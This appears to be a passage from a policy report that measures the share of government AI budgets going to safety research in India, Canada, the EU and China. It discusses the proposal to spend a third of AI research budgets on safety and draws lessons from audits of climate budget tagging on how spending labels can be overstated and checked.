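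The other four could include safety research. One develops machine unlearning, which could be used to remove a model's knowledge of how to make a weapon or of somebody's medical records. The others are a toolkit for auditing algorithms, a risk assessment framework for language models, and a project on explainable AI for security. If all eight projects cost the same and these four counted in full, safety's share of the mission would be 0.1 percent. Depending on what the project plans contain, the share could be zero.

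The five-year plan is also a poor guide to the safety share in any single year. India budgeted Rs 552 crore for the mission in 2024-25, later cut this to Rs 173 crore, and then budgeted Rs 2,000 crore for the following year, according to Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*. Spread evenly over five years, the safety allocation would be Rs 4.1 crore a year. That is 2.4 percent of the revised budget for the first year and 0.2 percent of the next year's budget, so an analyst who divided this average by each year's budget could report a twelvefold fall in the safety share even though the allocation hadn't changed.

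### How the choice of total changes the share

Canada has published enough to compare safety spending with several totals, the narrowest of which covers only research. Canada's three research councils awarded C$936.8 million for AI-related projects in roughly seven years up to 2024, or about C$134 million a year. At that pace they would award C$669 million over five years. The table adds to that the C$50 million for the institute from 2026, then replaces the research total with the whole strategy, and finally adds investments that aren't ordinary spending. The last column adds LawZero's C$150 million to both the safety spending and the total.

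| What the total includes | Total without LawZero (C$ million) | Safety share | Share with LawZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 719 | 7.0% | 23.0% |
| All programmes in the 2026 strategy | 2,700 | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Plus the stake in Cohere | 4,300 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Plus Bell Canada's data centre project | 56,800 | 0.09% | 0.35% |

Safety's share of Canadian AI spending therefore ranges from 0.09 to 23 percent, although the government's safety commitments are the same in every row. The research row is the roughest estimate, because it projects past awards forward and assumes none of them were for safety.

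The research-only total is best for judging whether scientists work on safety or capabilities. The programme total is better for judging a government's priorities, because a minister could have moved money from adoption to the safety institute. The last row is useful for neither purpose, because it counts the C$52.5 billion that Bell plans to spend on an AI hub in Saskatchewan, which no minister could have spent on safety grants.

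The Cohere stake, of up to C$1.6 billion, is public money, but the government receives shares that it may one day sell at a profit. The stake is therefore a much smaller subsidy than a grant of the same size. Outsiders can't estimate its likely cost well because the AI minister, Evan Solomon, has said the terms will stay private, according to BetaKit's *Q&A*.

Guarantees are even harder to add up. Canada wants its companies to have access to 500 megawatts of AI computing, and may back the construction of data centres or promise to buy computing time and resell it. If it guaranteed a C$1 billion loan with a 5 percent chance of losing the whole sum, the expected cost would be C$50 million, the same as the safety institute's new funding, but the government could accurately announce C$1 billion in support. Solomon says the government hasn't chosen which instruments to use, so the table can't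 include an amount.

Some other items only partly count as AI spending. *Canada announces $1B in funding for digital overhaul of public services*, from Biometric Update, reports that Canada's 2026 budget gives C$1 billion over five years to a new body that will lead the adoption of AI "and other emerging technologies" in public services. Adding all of it to the strategy would lower the institute's share from 1.9 to 1.4 percent. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* reports about C$742 million of investment in an earlier national AI strategy since 2017. To avoid double counting, an analyst would have to check how much of that the research councils' figure already includes.

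### The European Union and China

Public AI spending in the European Union comes from the EU's own budget and those of its 27 member states. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2024 that the Commission lacked the governance tools and information to coordinate its AI measures effectively with national ones. An analyst who wants to calculate safety's share of European spending therefore has to establish the total first, and should keep EU and national programmes separate because projects often draw on both.

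In China, central ministries, provinces and state-backed investment funds all pay for AI, and no official total with a separate amount for safety appears to be public. Chinese institutes do publish research on AI governance. For the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a team led by Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge used 22 indicators to assess how well 24 countries were prepared for the risks of advanced AI. They found most countries stronger in institutions than in technical safety and evaluation.

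Such a score can't be used to estimate spending, because the assessment covers arrangements such as laws, standards, testing and incident reporting. A country can pass a good law at little cost, or fund an expensive laboratory without passing one. The assessment also leaves out military AI. Without figures for safety spending and total AI spending, any percentage for China would be a guess.

### The call for a third

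The best-known target for safety spending comes from a 2024 paper by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, who called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They argued that safety research was far behind while companies raced to make AI more capable.

The target applies to research and development, so it is unfair to test it against a total that includes retraining workers or buying shares in companies. "Ethical use" includes fairness and privacy, so the spending counted toward the target should roughly match spending on trustworthy AI.

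Safety gets less than a third of every budget examined here, even on these generous terms. In Canada it gets 23 percent of research money if LawZero counts, and 7 percent if it doesn't. In India, the innovation centre is the closest thing to a research budget, and the safe and trusted AI line is 1 percent of the centre and that line combined. The FAS study of NSF's computer science grants put trustworthy AI at 10 to 15 percent. Companies may be no closer to a third. Gan cites Anthropic's figures for one week in 2026, when about 6 percent of the company's research computing went to safety.

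People who accept the need for more safety research can still object to the one-third target, for example because researchers haven't agreed on the definition that a precise fraction needs. Under Silva's narrower definition, FAS's 10 to 15 percent might shrink to about 2 percent. A funder could reach a third under the wide definition while spending only about 5 percent on preventing misuse and loss of control. Separate targets for safety and for trustworthy AI would solve most of this problem.

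Another objection is that too few researchers could make good use of the money. A third of India's research budget, as defined above, is Rs 664 crore, which would pay for about 260 projects at the average cost of the eight selected. India probably does not have that many good proposals. A third of the $2.8 billion American request is about $940 million a year, enough for nearly 1,900 awards of $500,000 each. That is almost twice as many as FAS's broad search of NSF's computer science awards found in a typical year. CAISI already struggles to hire people who can test advanced models. If funding grows faster than the number of researchers, the money may go to weak projects or to existing work under a new name.

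This is a good argument against reaching a third next year but a weaker one against reaching it eventually, because the number of researchers depends partly on funding. Funders can pay for doctoral places and attract scientists from neighbouring fields. Some safety research can also use more money without many more people. LawZero, for example, will spend part of its grant on computing. If Canada's 7 percent share grew by 40 percent a year, it would pass a third in the fifth year, which is roughly how long it takes to train a new researcher.

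The most basic objection is that a share is the wrong thing to target. If Canada had cut C$1 billion of computing from its 2024 package, safety's share would have risen from 2.1 to 3.6 percent without any additional safety research. Countries can also use each other's safety findings, so a small country could reasonably spend heavily on one neglected problem, or little at all if others had covered the field. On this view, a funder should list the research that needs doing, estimate its cost, and ignore the percentage. The counterargument is that if more capable systems create more danger, safety research has to grow with capabilities research, and targeting a share is a simple way to ensure that.

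### What the best share depends on

Gan's model makes this disagreement more precise. In it, an AI company divides its chips between capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. The company takes 18 months to go from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top experts, and its stock of chips doubles every six months. In the model, danger grows with capability, and safety knowledge reduces all later danger.

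Safety research has diminishing returns. If s is safety's percentage of the chips, which starts at 5, the speed of learning compared with the start is

learning speed = ½ + ½ √(s / 5).

The first half is learning that needs no dedicated chips, such as what a company finds out from models already in use. Doubling safety's share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

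At the start, safety has 9 percent of the chips used for research. Raising this to a third would mean taking chips either from customers or from capabilities research. Gan's equations give these results for the two cases:

| | Start | A third, taken from customers | A third, taken from capabilities research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 50% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Safety research | 5% | 25% | 18.3% |
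| Customers | 45% | 25% | 45% |
| Speed of safety learning | 1 | 1.62 | 1.46 |
| Main cost | None | Customers lose 25% of services during the period | The most capable AI arrives 1.8 months later |

Most of Gan's comparisons allow a smaller loss to customers, 11.5 percent of services, which is enough to give safety 23 percent of research chips. Concentrating the safety work early, with the same loss of services, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial chance is lower. The starting risks are judgments taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results depend on those judgments and aren't forecasts.

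The best share depends partly on how much researchers can learn about safety without dedicated chips. If they can learn a lot, extra chips add little, and slowing capabilities research to give them more time becomes more attractive. But with a delay, the company spends longer at each dangerous level of capability, customers wait longer for better models, and a rival may catch up, which is why Gan limits the delay to 12 months. The best source of the chips depends on how many of them customers could use once the race to build the most capable AI is over. If customers could use nearly all of them, finishing late means a large loss, and customers should give up chips first. Otherwise, capabilities research should contribute too.

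Gan's results give some support to a simple rule like spending a third on safety. A company that commits to a fixed share before it knows how well safety research works does almost as well as one that knows in advance, as long as safety research doesn't also advance capabilities. If it does, the choice of share matters more, because safety research then also changes how fast the danger arrives.

Whether a share or an absolute amount is the better target for safety depends on one of Gan's assumptions. Gan's equation makes learning depend on safety's share of the chips, not their number, so a safety team that keeps 5 percent has twice as many chips after six months but learns no faster. If that is true, a share is the right target. If researchers learn as much from a given experiment however many chips the rest of the company has, an absolute budget is better. Gan doesn't test the assumption,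 so the model can't show which target is right.

It also can't determine the best share for a particular government, since governments face different trade-offs. If Canada moved money from Cohere to safety research, the world's most capable AI would probably arrive at about the same time, so Canada would gain the extra learning but mostly lose the benefit of slowing down. The case for spending early applies to governments more directly. Safety knowledge can only help systems built after it is gained, so knowledge gained in 2026 can make more systems safer than knowledge gained in 2031. Two five-year budgets with the same safety share can therefore differ greatly in value if one leaves most of the money to the final year.

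## How labels mislead and how to check them

Governments have little experience of labelling AI spending by purpose, but they have labelled climate spending for more than 25 years. Officials mark each project or budget line by its purpose and add up the marked money, a practice called budget tagging. Spending labelled as climate spending counts towards the amounts governments have promised to spend on the climate. Auditors and academics have repeatedly found the labelled totals too high, and a label for AI safety would be open to most of the same errors.

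### Climate markers and coefficients

The OECD's committee of aid donors agreed its first climate label in 1998. It is one of the Rio markers, named after the 1992 environmental summit in Rio de Janeiro. According to the OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), donors give each project one of three scores for each environmental objective:

- Principal (2): the donor would not have funded the project but for this objective.
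- Significant (1): the project has another main purpose, but the donor designed or adjusted it to serve this objective too.
- Not targeted (0): the donor examined the project and found that it doesn't pursue the objective in any significant way.

A blank means that nobody has assessed the project, which is different from a zero.

The scores record a project's intentions, not its results. A project to help clinics cope with diseases that climate change is making more common can get the marker for adaptation, which means preparing for a changing climate, but a project to treat the same diseases can't get it if its documents never mention climate change. A project that only avoids environmental damage scores zero.

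The OECD describes the markers as qualitative, but the European Union turned them into sums of money. The European Commission multiplies the cost of each item by 100 percent if it expects the item to contribute substantially to climate goals, by 40 percent if it expects a moderate contribution, and by zero otherwise. A €10 million railway with a coefficient of 40 percent therefore adds €4 million to the EU's climate spending, although nobody has identified which €4 million of the cost served climate goals.

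### What the audits found

Donors have both overused and underused the markers. For *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?* (2010), the working paper for a 2011 journal article, Michaelowa and Michaelowa checked 636,962 aid projects from 21 donor countries, covering 1995 to 2008. They searched the project descriptions for keywords, judged the tens of thousands of results by hand, and rechecked every marked project that the search had missed.

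Donors had marked 10,414 projects as relevant to the climate. Of these, 41 percent clearly were, 31 percent clearly weren't, and 28 percent had descriptions too thin to tell. The marked projects included a festival of love films, a study of elephant calls and a tobacco control scheme. Donors had also left the marker off 3,254 projects that would help to limit emissions, more than the 2,798 such projects they had marked.

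Carelessness and confusion about the definition explain some of these mistakes, but politics also seems to have played a part. For each extra percentage point of parliamentary seats that green parties held, donors were about 0.1 percentage points more likely to mark a project, whatever its content. Donors marked only 1.6 percent of all projects, so this amounts to one extra marker for every 16. The result wasn't statistically significant in every version of the analysis and can't prove a motive, but it is consistent with governments using labels to please voters.

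The error rate also depends on who checks the labels. In *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues re-examined all 5,200 projects that donors had reported as adaptation in 2012. They concluded that the lack of independent quality control made the data "almost entirely unreliable". In *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting*, Borst, Wencker and Niekler (2022) trained a language model on most of those judgments and ran it on 46,280 marked projects from five large donors. The model scored 75 percent of them lower than the donor had.

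In a separate set of 117 projects, experts with access to fuller project documents lowered the scores of 22 percent, while the model lowered 54 percent. After correcting for this difference, Borst and colleagues estimated that donors had overstated 32 percent of the 46,280 projects, with a plausible range of 20 to 48 percent. Short descriptions may explain part of the gap, because a correctly labelled project can look mislabelled if it is poorly described. Japan's descriptions were typically 78 characters long, compared with 315 for the other donors.

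The European Commission reported that the EU had spent €216 billion on climate action, or 20.1 percent of its 2014–2020 budget, just above the 20 percent target. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) puts the figure at around €144 billion, or 13 percent. The auditors kept the Commission's three coefficients but reconsidered which one applied to each large programme, using scientific studies, earlier audits and samples of projects. They call their figures indicative but say the Commission overstated climate spending by at least €72 billion.

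Farm spending accounted for more than 80 percent of the overstatement. For example, the Commission counted 40 percent of the spending on two rural development schemes as climate spending. Auditors sampled 78 projects from one scheme and found a link to climate action in only one. Of the 17 they sampled from the other, two had a link and ten were for local roads, which the auditors considered bad for the climate.

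The Commission also changed some labels retroactively. It applied the more generous coefficients of the next budget period to existing transport and energy projects, which raised their climate contribution from €11 billion to €21 billion. Without the extra €10 billion, the reported share would have been about 19.2 percent, and the EU would have missed its target.

Later EU programmes have repeated some of these errors. Member states tagged €275 billion of the EU's pandemic recovery fund as climate spending. The European Court of Auditors' *Green transition* (2024) estimates that this was probably €34.5 billion too much. The auditors examined 55 measures and parts of measures in four countries and found 19 coefficients that weren't fully justified. Slovakia, for instance, tagged tourism plans for two national parks as 100 percent climate adaptation. Governments could split a mixed measure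 and tag each part separately, but 44 percent of the climate total came from measures they had not split.

The Commission has proposed keeping the three coefficients for 2028–2034. The European Court of Auditors' *EU budget 2028-2034* (2026) warns that some are again too high and that the totals will still be based on estimates, not actual spending. The proposal has no coefficient for digital spending, the category that would include AI.

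Even when a label is right, governments may pay out much less than they promised. *The Climate Finance Files* (Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz, 2026) matched rich countries' promises of climate finance to the payments that followed. It found $60.4 billion of payments in 2024, compared with $101.6 billion in the official statistics, which mostly record promises. Some of the gap is probably due to timing, since projects such as power stations take years to build.

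Accounting rules can also inflate a total. Gabbatiss (2026) reported in *UK relied on £2bn of ‘questionable accounting’ to hit its climate-aid goal* that Britain needed £2 billion of "questionable accounting" to reach its £11.6 billion target for climate aid. Countries also generally count loans at full value even though the borrower has to repay much of the money, according to Devpolicy Blog's *Australia's climate finance test at COP31* (2026). A government would make a similar mistake if it counted its shares in AI companies as grants.

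### Which lessons apply to AI

The clearest difference between climate spending and AI safety spending is that emissions can be measured. An auditor can check whether emissions from European farms fell after the climate spending (they haven't fallen since 2010). Researchers haven't agreed on a unit of safety, so an auditor can't measure how much a grant improved it.

Climate adaptation is a better comparison for AI safety than emissions cuts, because neither adaptation nor AI safety has a common unit of measurement. The estimated share of adaptation projects that were overstated was 32 percent by one standard and 75 percent by another, and results for AI safety labels could easily depend as much on the checker's definition. Even for emissions, having a common unit helped the EU less than it might have, because the Commission's tracking system never measured how the spending affected emissions.

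Governments also have different incentives when labeling climate spending and AI safety spending. A climate label usually helps a government meet a promise, so the errors that matter most are exaggerations. An AI safety label earns credit in some places, but American agencies now have reason to present testing as a contribution to national dominance, so they may spend more on safety than one would estimate from their labels.

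In one respect, AI safety spending should be easier to check than climate spending. Climate auditors deal with tens of thousands of projects, whereas the first round of Britain's Alignment Project, for example, funded only 60. One person could read all 60 awards in a few days.

### Four errors and their direction

| Error | Climate example | Effect on reported safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling an old programme | The EU's transport and energy projects | Growth looks too high, and so does the total if the work isn't safety research |
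| Counting a whole project for a minor safety aim | Recovery measures that nobody split | Too high |
| Putting safety work under "innovation" or "security" | Unmarked projects that limit emissions | Too low |
| Leaving a safety line unspent | Climate finance promised but not paid | Too high |

It would be a mistake to report an institute's existing budget as new safety spending just because its name has changed, as AISI's has.

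These errors can cancel out. If a government counts £10 million of ordinary robotics as safety and puts £10 million of real safety research under innovation, its safety total is right even though both entries are wrong. An analyst who looks only for exaggeration would remove the robotics, miss the research and end up with a less accurate total than the government's. Checking labels properly therefore includes searching for safety work that isn't labelled as safety.

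### Checking one programme

An analyst can compare a safety label with five kinds of record:

1. The call for proposals. Does it ask for work to reduce serious harm from AI? If the programme is older than its label, did the call change when the label did?
2. The awards. Which projects did the funder choose, and how much of each budget is for safety? The OECD's test works here: would the funder have paid for the project without its safety aim?
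3. The staff. Has the organisation filled the research posts it promised, or are they still vacant?
4. The payments. How much has left the funder's account, according to its annual accounts or spending data?
5. The publications. Did the researchers do the safety work in their plans?

The last check needs the most caution. Good research can fail, take years to be published or stay secret, so a lack of papers doesn't prove that the money went elsewhere, though papers on a different subject are stronger evidence that it did.

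Suppose a government announces a three-year, £50 million AI safety programme, and an analyst checks it at the end of the third year. The calls for proposals show that £10 million belongs to an older warehouse robot scheme, whose goal is still faster picking. Of the other £40 million, the funder committed only £34 million, with £5 million for a testing team and £29 million for grants.

The analyst then reads the awards. Grants worth £8 million have no safety aim. Another £12 million is for a hospital chatbot, of which £3 million is budgeted for testing whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice. The analyst keeps the £3 million and removes the other £9 million. This leaves £12 million of grants and the £5 million team.

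The team hired eight people instead of the planned 20 and spent £2 million. The funder paid out only £9 million of the £12 million in grants because some projects closed early. One £2 million project set out to make a model more honest, but its papers are mostly about making the model more accurate. The analyst adds a capabilities label, which moves the project from the strict count to the broad count.

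| Record | What the analyst removes | £ million removed | £ million left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Nothing yet | 0 | 50 |
| Calls for proposals | Old robotics scheme | 10 | 40 |
| Awards | Money never committed | 6 | 34 |
| Awards | Grants with no safety aim | 8 | 26 |
| Awards | Rest of the chatbot project | 9 | 17 |
| Staff | Unspent money for the testing team | 3 | 14 |
| Payments | Grant money not paid out | 3 | 11 |
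| Publications | Project that also advanced capabilities | 2 | 9 |

The strict count is £9 million, or 18 percent of the announced sum, and the broad count is £11 million, or 22 percent. Under the EU's method, an official would have reported £50 million with a coefficient of 100 percent, or £20 million with a coefficient of 40 percent.

The range is narrow because the chatbot's budget listed the safety tests separately. If it hadn't, the whole project would have gone into the broad count only. The range would be £6 million to £20 million, assuming the funder paid for the project in full.

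The analyst still has to look for safety work outside the programme. If an innovation fund paid £4 million for research on detecting deception in language models, the government's strict total would be £13 million, while the programme's own figure would remain £9 million. If the analyst checks after only one year, unpaid grants and empty posts might just mean that the programme started slowly, so that money should be recorded as pending.

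### What governments could publish

Outsiders could check labels much faster if funders gave every AI project two scores, one for safety and one for capabilities. Funders would use the OECD's three levels and leave the scores blank for projects nobody has assessed. The scores would sort projects into the strict and broad counts, as the two labels for grants do. Where safety was a secondary aim, only safety work with its own budget would count, which avoids an arbitrary coefficient like 40 percent.

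According to the European Court of Auditors, France scores government spending for environmental harm as well as benefit, on a scale from −1 to 3, while the EU tracks only benefits. Greater AI capability isn't a harm in itself, but scoring projects for capabilities as well as safety would keep those that advance both from looking like pure safety work.

The scores would be of little use without data on each project. A public table could have one row per award, with the funding call it came from, a full description, both scores, the amount awarded and the amount paid so far. Rivera and colleagues had to match promises and payments across separate databases using statistical methods and AI tools. A funder could make that unnecessary by giving each award a single reference number and using it in the records of both promises and payments. Some projects, such as tests of whether a model can help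 build weapons, may need to stay secret, but the funder could still publish their combined cost.

Someone outside the funder should then check a sample of the scores, including those for secret projects. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* describes reviewers of climate markers who aren't responsible for meeting politicians' targets and don't report to anyone who is. Denmark's auditor general and Britain's aid watchdog have also examined their countries' climate figures. National audit offices could do the same for AI and publish how often they disagreed with the funder, and in which direction.

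The scoring itself should be cheap. Suppose a funder makes 1,000 AI awards a year, averaging £500,000 each. If scoring takes ten minutes per award and auditors spend half an hour on each of 200 awards, the work takes about 267 hours. At £60 an hour, that is £16,000, or about 0.003 percent of the £500 million in awards. Tracking payments and separating safety work within mixed projects would cost more, especially where many local bodies handle the money. The extra work for member states led the European Commission to reject an earlier recommendation to monitor how climate projects were carried out. A government could limit the burden by requiring separate safety budgets only for large awards.

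A more serious objection is that officials and applicants can game the tags. If a safety score helps a minister meet a target, officials have a reason to score generously and applicants have a reason to add a paragraph about safety. The EU's climate record supports this worry, since the Commission exceeded its 20 percent target only after rescoring old projects. But the recovery fund's auditors found that its climate target also led governments to include measures with a real link to the climate, so a target can change what governments fund as well as how they describe it. Safetywashing can also happen without official tags, and it is harder to expose when nobody publishes project data.

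Governments can make gaming harder by fixing the definitions before awarding money and requiring a published reason for any later change to the scores. They could also publish scores for a few years before setting a target. If auditors still disagreed with a third of the safety scores after that, a target based on them would mostly reward generous scoring.
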